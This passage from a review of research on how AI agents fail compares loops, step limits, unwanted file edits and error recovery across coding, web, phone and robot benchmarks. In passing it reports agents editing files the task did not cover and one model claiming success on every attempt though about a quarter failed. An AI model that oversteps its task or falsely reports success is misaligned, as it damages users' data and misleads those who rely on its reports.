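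Of the lost edits, five were identical to the reference patch apart from spacing, 25 were close to it, 66 matched it partly and one didn't match. Kim and colleagues extracted the five identical patches from the trajectories and submitted them to the benchmark's tests, and all five passed. A checkpoint that saved the first patch to pass the tests would have rescued those runs. They did not run an agent with such a checkpoint, so its effect on the agent's later behaviour is unknown.

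The gain would be small in any case. Five runs are 0.14% of the 3,500 in this part of the study, and even if all 25 close matches were also correct, the total would be under 1%. A checkpoint also needs a test that fails before the repair and passes after it. The benchmark includes one for every task, but new bug reports often come without one. The researchers estimate that running the tests after every edit could require 10 to 40 times as many test runs.

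Coherence collapse may nevertheless persist as models grow. Its rate over all runs, calculated from the published shares, is 7% for GPT-5 and 13% for Qwen3-32B. It hardly changed between the two Qwen3-Coder models, with 59 cases out of 500 for the smaller and 55 for the larger, while their other wrong patches fell from 95 to 70. But with so few cases, only two model sizes and one attempt at each task, collapse could also have declined by a quarter without the difference showing up. The loss of good patches in particular might persist, because an agent has to write a good patch before it can destroy one, and stronger agents write good patches more often.

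### How frontier models fail on hard tasks

Shi and colleagues labelled 6,028 failed runs from three models that were at the frontier in early 2026. Each model ran in its own company's harness and in Terminus-2, a simple harness that gives every model the same command line. The table shows the percentage of failed runs with each label, first for the company's harness and then for Terminus-2.

| Failure mode | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
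|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong factual answer | 27.3 / 26.6 | 26.4 / 23.2 | 25.0 / 24.5 |
| Specific bug in the code's logic | 20.2 / 18.8 | 22.5 / 17.7 | 17.7 / 15.3 |
| Passed the supplied tests, failed hidden ones | 9.6 / 4.9 | 6.9 / 10.0 | 8.7 / 8.8 |
| Required file or answer missing | 1.4 / 4.9 | 4.1 / 5.0 | 6.9 / 7.3 |
| Blocked by the environment | 3.5 / 9.3 | 2.9 / 4.2 | 3.9 / 4.1 |
| Syntax error | 0.6 / 1.4 | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 1.4 |

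Errors of knowledge and reasoning are the most common failures for every model in both harnesses. The tasks come from 45 benchmarks, including exams and fact-finding questions as well as programming, which helps explain why wrong factual answers rank first. The models also still make trivial mistakes. They sometimes submit code that doesn't run, and in up to 7% of failures they don't produce the required file or answer.

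Failing the hidden tests after passing the supplied ones is particularly awkward for users, because the agent did check its work and found no errors. A harness that reminds the agent to run the tests wouldn't help. Better tests might help, and so might an agent that considers which cases the supplied tests leave out.

The table can't show whether loops have disappeared, because looping wasn't one of the labels. A run that looped until its time ran out would count as a timeout, and the table merges timeouts with other labels under "others". It also includes no weaker models, so it can't show a trend.

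Other results from the same team suggest that weaker models still repeat themselves more. On easy tasks they used far more text to reach the right answer, 6.14 times as much on one set of factual questions, and the researchers traced the extra turns mainly to misunderstood instructions and repeated tool calls. In a later test on 82 hard tasks, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro timed out in 18.7% of their runs, and six lower-scoring models in 36.7%. These rates cover all runs, so they avoid the problems of shares. But the time limit was typically only 20% above the fastest frontier model's time, or up to three hours if every model had failed. The weaker models may have timed out in some runs only because they were slow.

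### Is the model or the system design to blame?

Another view is that many of these failures come from how people build agent systems rather than from weaknesses in the model. If so, better models won't remove them. The best-known version of this view concerns multi-agent systems, where several copies of a model take different roles, such as programmer and reviewer, and pass work to each other.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent systems. From a close reading of 150 runs, they developed MAST, a list of 14 failure modes. Human annotators who applied it agreed with a kappa of 0.88. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the study as attributing 41.8% of failures to problems with the specification or design of the system, 36.9% to breakdowns between agents, such as one ignoring what another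 had told it, and 21.3% to failure to check the result.

Meiklejohn (2026) also reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that the systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and that adding a check against the overall objective improved results by 15.6%. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy". *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes that passage to argue for systems in which several agents do the same work and vote on the result.

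Design can remove some failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to label failures of an agent that investigates faults, and attributed 44.2% of them to system design and 23.5% to poor checking. As a remedy, it moved memory, stopping and checking from the model to ordinary code. If code decides when the work is finished, the model can't stop too early. The code may still make the wrong decision, so removing a failure mode this way doesn't guarantee that the task gets solved.

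The MAST percentages are weaker evidence about what better models could fix. MAST sorts failures by type, and a type listed under "system design" can still depend on the model. Step repetition is listed there, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated itself far less than the 32-billion-parameter model did in SWE-agent, with the same design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) goes further and treats step repetition as a failure that doesn't arise when each agent keeps its own context. That is hard to reconcile with the many single agents that loop when no other agent's context is involved.

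The models that Cemri and colleagues compared (GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama) were also old, and well behind those in the other studies here. A strong model may succeed despite a design flaw that makes a weak one fail. For instance, a written plan greatly helped the smallest Nemotron-3 model but did not improve the success rates of the larger two. To show that a failure is structural, researchers would have to keep one multi-agent system fixed, swap in better models and find that the failure is just as frequent.

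Shi and colleagues compared how much the model and the harness affect a single agent's scores. They fitted a statistical model to the scores of eight models, each in two harnesses, on 54 benchmarks, and allowed for how hard each benchmark was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst models differed by 0.451 and the best and worst harnesses by 0.087, so the choice of model mattered 5.2 times as much.

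That ratio depends heavily on which models are compared. The worst was GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model. Among GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap in the same analysis is 0.106, barely more than the gap between harnesses. Someone moving from a weak model to a strong one should expect most of the improvement to come from the model, but someone choosing between frontier models may gain about as much from the choice of harness.

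The harness can also have a large effect on how often agents run out of time. In the test on 82 hard tasks, the timeout rate was 42% in Terminus-2 and 26% in the alternative harnesses (the companies' own for GPT, Claude and Gemini, and Claude Code for the other models). This 16-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between the stronger and weaker models. Terminus-2 had no built-in tools for images or web searches, so some of its agents probably ran out of time on work that another harness would have made easy.

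## Labelled runs of web, phone and tool-using agents

A software agent that runs out of time may be looping, stuck or just slow. These cases are also hard to tell apart in studies of agents that operate websites, phones and office tools, because most of these studies stop an agent after 30 or 50 steps and often give every run that reaches the limit the same label.

### What a step limit hides

Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, tested agents on 300 tasks in 20 web applications that resemble services such as Slack, Dropbox and Airbnb. Each run could contain at most 50 browser actions. With eight models in a simple harness called GenericAgent, 878 of 1,683 failed runs reached the limit. That is a share of 52%, and the rate over all 2,400 runs is 37%. (The published success rates of the eight models imply about 1,900 failures, not 1,683. That would lower the share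 to 46% but leave the rate unchanged.)

Five other setups used harnesses built for programming agents. There, only 92 of 633 failed runs reached the limit, a share of 15% and a rate of 6%. The differences between models are large:

| Model and harness | Failed runs, out of 300 | Reached the limit, share of failures | Reached the limit and failed, rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, GenericAgent | 224 | 69% | 52% |
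| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenCode | 156 | 32% | 17% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro, OpenCode | 118 | 20% | 8% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol, Codex | 113 | 8% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max Prime, OpenCode | 133 | 4% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 113 | 4% | 1% |

The two Claude models ran in different harnesses, so the fall from 52% to 1% between them may partly reflect the harness rather than progress in the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model that ran in both kinds of harness, solved 29.3% of the tasks in GenericAgent and 48.0% in OpenCode. Agents may also get more done in fifty steps in the programming harnesses, which have an action for filling in a form, whereas GenericAgent fills in one field at a time.

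Even within a single harness, the label covers very different runs. Kimi 3.1 Pro had to create a sales order from information in two other applications. It gathered the information, prepared the order and was probably a step or two from success when it reached the limit, with "Not Saved" still on the screen. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in GenericAgent, had to summarise a support ticket on a new page in a note-taking application. It spent all 50 steps in the ticketing application, and nothing suggests that it was getting closer to success.

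Raising the step limit helps to separate slow runs from stuck ones. *WorldBench*, which tests agents on editing office files, sending messages and managing calendars, tried limits between 10 and 50 steps. In the main experiment, where the limit was 30, Llama 3.3 70B reached it in 34% of its runs. Raising the limit from 30 to 50 steps increased its success rate by only 1.9 points, the largest gain among the six models tested. Most of the runs that reached 30 steps were therefore loops or dead ends. This makes sense, since the reference solutions contain only two to five substantive actions.

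Phone tasks gave a different result. Jang and colleagues allowed 50 steps on their simulated iPhone apps. On tasks that required working out the user's habits from data in several apps, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 17% by step 30 and 54% by step 50. With a 30-step limit, more than a third of its runs would have counted as failures instead of successes. Some of the runs that failed at 50 steps may also have succeeded with more steps.

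A step limit can therefore make loops seem to disappear faster than they do. If a stronger model also finishes tasks in fewer steps, fewer of its runs reach the limit, even if it loops just as often. Researchers could avoid this by checking the agent's last ten steps before labelling the run.

### What loops look like on a screen

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *BrowserForge*, looked for repetition before they considered the step limit. They trained a small model with 4 billion parameters, BrowserForge-4B, to operate websites from screenshots alone, then used fixed rules to sort 100 of its runs on live websites:

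| Pattern | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|
| Clicked the same point at least four times while the page stayed the same | 29% |
| Went back at least three times | 22% |
| Ended with at least five scrolls in a row | 20% |
| Finished or gave a final answer | 11% |
| Met a block such as a CAPTCHA | 9% |
| Reached the 30-step limit without any of the patterns above | 8% |
| Took no action | 1% |

Only 8% of the runs count as reaching the 30-step limit because, under the labelling rules, a run that loops until step 30 counts as a loop.

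Tang and colleagues probably overstate the amount of unproductive repetition when they apply that description to the first three patterns, which make up 71% of runs. Only 11 of the 100 runs ended cleanly, yet the model succeeded on 33.3% of the whole benchmark, according to a judge model. If the sample is typical, about 22 successful runs must have received some other label. Many of them were probably labelled as repetition, since someone comparing three products, for example, might well press the back button three times.

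The repeated clicks are harder to excuse. A click that misses its target produces no error message, so the agent has to notice that the page hasn't changed. Frontier models miss as well. Jang and colleagues counted how often a tap was followed by another within 60 pixels, which usually means the first one missed. When the Claude and GPT models worked from screenshots alone, this happened after 10% to 12% of taps. These repeat taps almost disappeared when agents could select a button by its identifier. The count doesn't show how many misses led to loops.

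Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, the small open model that swiped the same time picker 38 times, failed mainly by getting stuck in loops. When it received a text description of each screen as well as a screenshot, loops made up 60 of its 119 failures (50%), or 45% of its 133 runs. That is a very high rate for one failure mode, but it comes from one model in one setting.

This model solved 12.8% of the tasks using screenshots and ordinary taps, and 24.8% when it could call named operations, such as one for logging a meal. In one restaurant booking, it had spent 50 steps stuck on a page of search filters, but with the named operations it finished in 17. Jang and colleagues did not count the loops that remained, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from avoiding loops.

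Adding text descriptions of the screen raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 26% to 52%, but lowered that of GPT-5.4 Mini from 26% to 16%. Jang and colleagues suspect that the extra text, about 3,100 tokens per step, was more than the smaller model could use. A harness that helps a strong agent get out of dead ends may therefore create new ones for a weak agent.

### How the mix changes in stronger models

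In *WorldBench*, the weakest models failed most often by running out of steps, and the strongest by producing wrong output. These are shares of each model's failures, so they can understate how often a model reached the step limit. The limit accounts for 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures, the highest share of any model. EuroLLM-9B failed in 89% of its runs, so those failures make up about 38% of all its runs, but it reached the limit in 58%. In the remaining 20% of runs, it reached the limit but must have either received another label, such as an unwanted edit, or already completed the task.

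The same team also published rates for each model, including two sizes of Qwen3, which can be compared within the same family. An unwanted edit here means any change to an existing file that the task didn't require changing.

| | EuroLLM-9B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the limit, rate | 58% | 55% | 19% | 10% |
| Unwanted edits, rate (calculated) | 50% | 52% | 20% | 18% |
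| Task completed but with unwanted edits, rate (calculated) | 11% | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| Unwanted edits among completed tasks, conditional rate (calculated) | 50% | 51% | 18% | 17% |

From the smaller Qwen3 model to the larger, the rate of runs that reached the limit fell by a factor of 2.9 and the rate of unwanted edits by a factor of 2.7. These declines are nearly even, although unwanted edits had seemed to persist when measured as a share of failures. With both models, the agent completed the task but spoiled another file in about 11% of runs. This rate held steady because the larger model had more chances to fail this way, as with patch failures in the Nemotron-3 family. As a share of those chances, shown in the last row, these failures fell by almost two thirds.

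Unwanted edits may have stopped falling among the best models. Their rate was 20% for Qwen3 32B, 19% for GPT-5 and 18% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, differences small enough to be chance. The sizes of the last two models are not public, so this pattern can't be attributed to size. Some of the edits counted as unwanted may be harmless, because the scoring identifies the permitted files from the automatic checks. An agent that sensibly updated a related file that no check covered would get the same mark as one that damaged it.

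Many of the edits are clearly mistakes, though. One task asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark a building case as expired in the current year's register. The agent first marked it in an out-of-date copy, then found the right register and marked it there too. The check on the right register passed, so a test that looked only at the requested result would have counted the run as a success. (Whether an agent can undo such changes is a separate matter, which the evidence on irreversible actions takes up.)

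Frontier phone agents fail in a wider variety of ways than Qwen3.5. Jang and colleagues classified 422 failures from five frontier models that received text descriptions of the screen. The agent ran out of steps in 51% of these failures, stopped with much of the task undone in 26%, and stopped after meeting at least two thirds of the criteria in 23%. As shares of all 665 runs, these figures are about 32%, 17% and 15%.

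One weak model, GPT-5.4 Mini, distorts the middle figure. It gave up in 47% of its failures, or about 53 runs, which is nearly half of all the runs in that group. The other four models gave up in about 11% of their runs. These figures don't measure how often frontier agents looped.

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios involving email, calendars, customer service and similar work. A judge compared the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence and sorted the errors into types. Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models mostly fail by leaving out required calls, while weaker ones more often choose the wrong tool or repeat a call.

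Those figures are shares. The table below also gives approximate rates for LlamaIndex, one of the three harnesses, assuming that every incorrect sequence of calls received one label.

| Model | Overall score | Missing calls, share | Missing calls, rate (calculated) | Wrong or repeated calls, share | Wrong or repeated calls, rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 46% | 8% | 38% | 7% |
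| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 | 52% | 11% | 34% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.8 | 57% | 13% | 34% | 8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.8 | 40% | 10% | 43% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.1 | 55% | 14% | 35% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | 39% | 10% | 53% | 14% |

The results support half of the claim. Stronger models make somewhat fewer wrong and repeated calls, and DeepSeek-V3.2 makes about twice as many as Claude Opus 4.5. Missing calls show no clear relation to strength. The strongest model has the lowest rate of them, and GPT-OSS-120B, which scores near the bottom, has the highest. GPT-OSS-120B's mix of errors resembles GPT-5.2 Pro's, and similar training could be the reason, since the two models share a developer. Describing missing calls as a failure of strong models wrongly suggests that agents omit more calls as they improve.

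Omissions are still a large part of the remaining failures, and the best web agents also leave work unfinished. In 59% of the failures by the five programming-agent setups, the agent had met some of the criteria. GPT 6.1 Sol wrote all six files that one task required but left at least one on the local computer instead of putting it in the online folder. Claude Opus 5.5 said a page didn't exist and stopped, although every other agent found and published it.

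A harness can catch some omissions. Naik and colleagues added checks that used another model to inspect each proposed tool call for bad arguments, skipped tools and needless repetition. With these checks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 30 of the 151 scenarios it had previously failed and failed in only two of the 429 it had passed. But the checks run only when the agent proposes a call, so they can't help once it has stopped making calls.

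### Getting out of an error

Most of the counts above combine avoiding errors with recovering from them. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, measured recovery separately on 259 scientific problems that agents had to solve with specialised software tools. They defined the recovery rate as how often an agent's next action is correct after it has made a mistake.

Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, recovered from 29% of its errors early in a run. This rate later fell to 10% and stayed low. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 40% of its errors at steps 2–3 and 57% at steps 6–7. Its rate then dropped to 9% at steps 8–9 and rose to 63% at steps 10–12. Shen and colleagues interpret the dip as a difficult phase that strong models can escape. A simpler explanation is that a few difficult problems dominated steps 8–9, which is hard to rule out without knowing how many errors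 occurred at each step. Late steps also include only the runs that lasted that long. The early gap between the models is more trustworthy and much smaller than the late one.

Agents handled errors poorly across all the models. The typical model responded to 32.9% of error messages and corrected the faulty argument in 6.6% of cases. Shen and colleagues also found a typical identical-repetition rate of 64.3% (reported as a "loop escape" of 35.7%), even though the tools returned detailed error messages. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 tool calls per problem and solved 23.4% of the problems, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls and solved 41.3%.

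Training can change how an agent fails while its size stays fixed. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) describes an agent with 8 billion parameters that had to collect several facts from different web pages, such as the members of a committee, and combine them in one structured answer. The researchers gave it further reinforcement learning, with partial credit for incomplete answers, and tested it on 150 tasks. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

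| Outcome (calculated) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completely correct answer | 33 | 50 |
| Wrong or incomplete answer | 43 | 94 |
| No usable answer | 74 | 6 |

Total failures fell from 117 to 100, or from 78% to 67% of runs. But runs that ended in a flawed answer rose from 37% to 94% of failures. They also rose from 29% to 63% of all runs, so they became more common, not just a larger share of failures. Among runs that produced an answer, the share with a flawed one rose from 57% to 65%. Chance could explain this last increase, as could the difficulty of the tasks that the agent had previously failed to finish.

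Three kinds of failure persisted after training. Some agents kept searching for nearly the same phrase, some stopped after finding only part of a list, and others found the right facts but combined them wrongly, for example by repeating one value in every row. A longer context didn't fix these failures. When the researchers quadrupled it to 64,000 tokens, the trained agent produced an answer in 99.3% of runs, but its score for partly correct answers fell from 0.45 to 0.43.

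Even so, training nearly doubled the partial score from 0.25, so many of the flawed answers contained useful facts. The trained agent is probably better for users who check each entry, but it may be worse for those who assume that a finished table is complete, because the old agent's failures were easier to see.

### Does size predict robustness?

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, argues that size alone does not predict how robust an agent is. Roig examined 900 runs by three models on KAMI, a benchmark of file, spreadsheet and database tasks. On some tasks involving uncertainty, Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, did only slightly better than Granite 4 Small, with 32 billion. DeepSeek V3.1 was the most reliable, which Roig attributes mainly to reinforcement learning after the initial training.

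Because of the word "alone", one large model that does no better than a small one is enough to support the claim. But the three models come from different developers and differ in design, data and training as well as size. Granite's training may have made up for its smaller size, in which case a larger Granite model would do better still. These differences also mean the comparison can't establish that reinforcement learning explains DeepSeek's advantage.

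Same-family comparisons give a mixed answer. Going from 4 to 32 billion parameters in Qwen3 cut both unwanted edits and runs that reached the limit by almost two thirds. On the scientific problems, where Shen and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL without extended thinking, the gains were smaller and did not continue:

| Qwen3-VL model | All problems solved | Hardest problems solved |
|---|---|---|
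| 4 billion parameters | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| 8 billion | 23.4% | 7.0% |
| 32 billion | 27.4% | 14.5% |
| 235 billion | 23.9% | 4.6% |

The largest model did worse than the 32-billion-parameter model, and on the hardest problems it did worse than the smallest. There were only 79 of these problems, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could reverse the order. The largest model also uses only about 22 billion of its parameters at a time, fewer than the 32-billion-parameter model uses.

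Training made a bigger difference than size here. Shen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 11,000 successful runs, some of which included an error and its correction. It then solved 30.1% of the problems and 20.3% of the hardest ones, more than any of the four sizes solved without this training. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the tools, because training and testing used the same environment. A version trained without the corrected errors solved 26.6%, about nine problems fewer, which is weak evidence that training on corrected errors helped.

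## Labelled runs of embodied agents

Embodied agents act through a real or simulated robot. In some, a language model chooses high-level actions such as "walk to the kitchen" or "grab the wineglass", and other software turns each action into movement. In others, a *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and an instruction and outputs the movements of the arm and gripper itself.

A software command that fails usually changes nothing, so the agent can try another, but a failed grasp can make a task impossible to finish even when the plan is good. If the gripper closes slightly too soon, a pen can roll off the table and out of the arm's reach. Many simulators remove this risk. In VirtualHome, a simulated apartment, a failed action changes nothing and produces an error message. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated robot that picks up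 an object as soon as its arm comes near enough, so it can't fumble. Simulated runs are therefore better evidence about loops and dead ends than about unrecoverable errors.

### Loops in visual tasks

*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 17 visual tasks. A few are embodied, such as picking up a cube with a simulated robot arm or walking through a 3D maze, and most of the rest are picture puzzles. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 46.6% of the easy versions and 26.0% of the hard ones. GPT-4.1 labelled the runs and found loops in more than 60% of them. The figure was 87% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to operate screens. In 35% of its runs, this model also failed to use what earlier steps had shown, for example by walking into a wall it had already hit.

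These are rates over all runs. The label covers strict looping, but also agents that stick to one kind of action, such as swapping jigsaw pieces two at a time when a single command could rearrange them all. Swapping pairs is slow but can still solve the puzzle.

Repetition is normal when a robot arm moves in small steps, as it is when scrolling on a phone. In an example solution to the cube task, the arm descends with four identical commands and later moves backwards with seven. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to flag repetition only when it brought no progress, but the model had to judge progress from pictures, which is hard when each step moves the gripper only slightly.

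The high figure for UI-TARS fits the idea that weak models loop more. It is little evidence about the effect of size, because UI-TARS was also trained differently from the other models.

### Three sizes of one model in a simulated home

Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, testing three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld, a simulated home where objects are harder to find. At each step the model received a camera image and chose one action, with thinking off and the temperature at 0. Runs could last 20 steps in VirtualHome and 55 in ALFWorld. They defined a persistent loop as five identical requests in a row or six steps alternating between two actions.

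| | VirtualHome: 4B | 9B | 27B | ALFWorld: 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 5.5% | 10.0% | 62.5% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 26.9% |
| Tasks with at least one failed action | 64.5% | 53.5% | 29.0% | 73.9% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| Failed actions followed by the same request | 74.5% | 33.0% | 8.3% | 71.8% | 41.7% | 18.4% |
| Tasks solved despite a failed action | 5.4% | 9.3% | 37.9% | 1.0% | 5.6% | 25.7% |
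| Tasks with a persistent loop | 45.5% | 79.5% | 9.5% | 94.8% | 72.4% | 42.5% |

(The fourth row is a fraction of the tasks with a failed action.)

Larger models were much less likely to repeat an action that had just failed. They also seem much better at recovering from failed actions, but probably mostly because they are better at the tasks in general. The smallest model solved about 5% of VirtualHome tasks whether or not an action failed. The largest solved 38% of tasks with a failed action and, by calculation, about 73% of those without one. Harder tasks may produce more failed actions, which could explain some of this gap.

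In ALFWorld, persistent loops became steadily less common as models grew, but in VirtualHome their rate rose from 45.5% to 79.5% before dropping to 9.5%. With 200 tasks per model, these changes are too large to be due to chance.

Albinhassan and colleagues suggest that the smallest model's runs may have ended too early for it to loop, because the harness stopped a run after too many failed actions. A weak model can reach that limit early, while a somewhat better one keeps choosing actions that execute but make no progress until it runs out of steps.

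Longer survival clearly had this effect on how often the agents ran out of steps in ALFWorld:

| ALFWorld | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness ended the run after failed actions | 64.9% | 40.3% | 14.9% |
| Ran out of steps, rate | 32.1% | 35.1% | 44.8% |
| Ran out of steps, conditional rate among the other runs (calculated) | 91% | 59% | 53% |

The rate rises with size because the harness stops fewer of the larger models' runs. Among the runs that it didn't stop, the larger models ran out of steps less often. (Part of the fall between the first two sizes comes from the 9B model wrongly declaring itself finished in 18.7% of tasks.)

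But survival can't explain the whole rise in VirtualHome loops. The smallest model hit the limit on failed actions in 16.0% of tasks there and wrongly declared itself finished in another 7.0%. Even if none of those runs had looped before ending and all would have looped had they continued, the model's loop rate would have been 68.5%, still well below 79.5%. In ALFWorld, early stopping had little effect on the smallest model's loop rate. The harness cut short 64.9% of its runs, but 94.8% of all its runs contained a loop, so most of the shortened runs had looped before they ended.

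The kind of loop may matter as well. With the 9B model, 79.5% of VirtualHome tasks contained a loop but only 53.5% contained a failed action. So in at least 26% of tasks, the agent looped while every action succeeded, as it would if it kept walking back and forth between two rooms. The simulator reports each of these actions as a success, so the agent gets no error message that might prompt it to try something else. A medium-sized model might be good enough to choose valid actions but not to detect that they make no progress. A harness that blocked repeated failed calls wouldn't prevent these loops.

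### Training for robots doesn't prevent loops

The same tests included three models trained specifically for embodied tasks. In VirtualHome, MiMo-Embodied-7B looped in 43.5% of tasks, Embodied-R1.5-8B in 58.0% and RoboBrain2.0-32B in 50.0%. The 32-billion-parameter model looped at least as often as the 7-billion-parameter one, and about five times as often as Qwen3.5 27B. In ALFWorld, all three looped in 85% to 93% of tasks.

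The three models come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. None of them had trained on these simulators' commands. In ALFWorld, RoboBrain solved 9.7% of the tasks and repeated the same request after 84.3% of its failed actions.

Embodied-R1.5 looped differently. In VirtualHome, it repeated a failed request only 4.6% of the time, but after failing to operate an appliance, it could keep turning left and right until the run ended. Counting only exact repeats would have made it look the least prone to looping of the models.

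Changing the harness had a larger effect than changing the model. Albinhassan and colleagues built a harness that first has the model look for the objects it needs, then searches for a plan, ruling out any action whose preconditions aren't met, such as putting a glass into a closed dishwasher. With this harness, the 4B model solved 94.5% of VirtualHome tasks and 90.3% of ALFWorld tasks, far more than the 27B model did when it chose each action directly. The method needs a formal description of how every action works, which is easy to supply for a simulator but much harder for a real kitchen.

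The remaining failures were mainly perceptual. For instance, an agent left a fork out of its plan because the fork blended into the tabletop. These failures didn't become rarer between 9 and 27 billion parameters, but there were too few to establish a trend. The two larger models together failed on only three tasks in VirtualHome and nine in ALFWorld.

### Plans for objects that aren't there

An agent can also fail before it moves, by planning to use something that doesn't exist. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, gave models from 2024 and 2025 a household task and a list of the objects present, and asked for a formal statement of the goal. They then introduced mismatches between the task and the list. The table shows how often two Llama models included the absent objects in VirtualHome:

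| Mismatch | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The task mentions an irrelevant object that isn't there | 60.5% | 21.0% |
| The list uses synonyms for the objects' names | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| The list lacks some of the objects needed | 36.6% | 46.7% |
| The list lacks all of the objects needed | 66.5% | 60.1% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that larger models make fewer of these errors. In this pair of models, that is clearly true only for irrelevant objects. When objects the task needed were missing, the larger model did slightly better in one case and worse in the other. The two models also come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

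A plan can avoid absent objects and still not make sense. When a model had to turn on a washing machine in a home without one, it turned on the shower. It should have refused or returned an empty plan. Among responses from five of the larger models that mentioned no absent object, only 3% to 20% were refusals or empty plans when some of the needed objects were missing. When all of them were missing, the share rose to between 17% and 74%, and was about two thirds or more for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

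Thinking reduced one kind of error but increased another. Gemini 2.5 Flash included irrelevant objects 0.2% of the time with thinking on, compared with 5.2% without it. But when all the needed objects were missing, it included the missing objects 61.9% of the time with thinking and 47.1% without. Smaller thinking models sometimes wrote that the washing machine wasn't on the list, then inferred from the task that it must be there.

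That reasoning makes more sense in a real home, where a robot's list of objects is seldom complete and the sensible response is to go and look. The models in this test couldn't look, but they improved when the researchers named the missing objects and asked for a new answer. When all the needed objects were missing, this cut Llama 3 8B's rate from 66.5% to 25.4%. An agent that acted on its plan would get similar information from its first failed action, so it could probably recover from some of these errors.

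Larger models can also report success on tasks they haven't finished. Shaji and colleagues asked four large models to swap a mug and a cube, which requires putting one of them down somewhere else first. DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 75.5% of 306 attempts but reported success in all of them, so about 75 of its reports were false. The researchers ran a heavily compressed version of the model, which may have done worse than the original. In informal tests, models with around 24 billion parameters couldn't string the actions together or generated text endlessly. A model that never gets through the task has little opportunity to report success wrongly, so this failure, too, could be more common in larger models because they get far enough to make it.

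### Slips and recovery on a real arm

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four systems on a cheap robot arm with imprecise motors and some play in its joints. Three were vision-language-action models, and the fourth, ACT, learned only by imitating demonstrations. They trained each system on 100 human-controlled demonstrations per task, then ran 20 trials of each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen into a holder.

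| | SmolVLA | ACT | Wall-X | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials solved, out of 80 | 26 | 27 | 41 | 45 |
| Loops, share of failed trials | 94% | 92% | 100% | 91% |
| Loops, rate over all trials (calculated) | 64% | 61% | 49% | 40% |
| Acting on a false belief about the scene, rate over all trials (calculated) | 48% | 65% | 30% | 20% |
| Recoveries, out of recorded opportunities | 1 of 31 | 2 of 31 | 8 of 39 | 8 of 26 |

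Loops appear in more than 90% of every system's failures, but their rate over all trials is about a third lower for the strongest system than for the two weakest. Failures from acting on a false belief, such as carrying on to the box after dropping the snack, vary more between systems, with a rate of 20% for π0.5 and 65% for ACT. Unstable grasps follow almost the same pattern as loops, probably because an arm that keeps missing an object also keeps reaching for it.

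This is consistent with an uneven decline in which stronger systems improve faster at tracking the scene than at gripping. But the labels overlap heavily. Yu and Qiu say each failed trial received one main label, yet the published shares add up to far more than 100%, so most failures must have received several. We can't tell from the counts whether a slip caused a loop or the reverse.

Recovery differs more clearly. The two stronger systems recovered 16 times in 65 opportunities, and the two weaker ones 3 times in 62. The published figures don't show how many of the other slips were unrecoverable, because they don't separate a pen that was out of reach from one that the arm could have picked up again. It is also unclear what counted as an opportunity, since ACT failed 53 trials but had only 31 opportunities, even though the definition includes every failure event.

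The systems differ in design, earlier training and size, so the differences in their results can't be attributed to size. The task mattered at least as much as the system. Every system moved the pen in at least 70% of trials, and none sorted the blocks in more than 10%. The arm may cause some slips whatever model controls it, but the tasks are possible, since people completed them on the same arm when they recorded the demonstrations.

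### When a slow agent looks stuck

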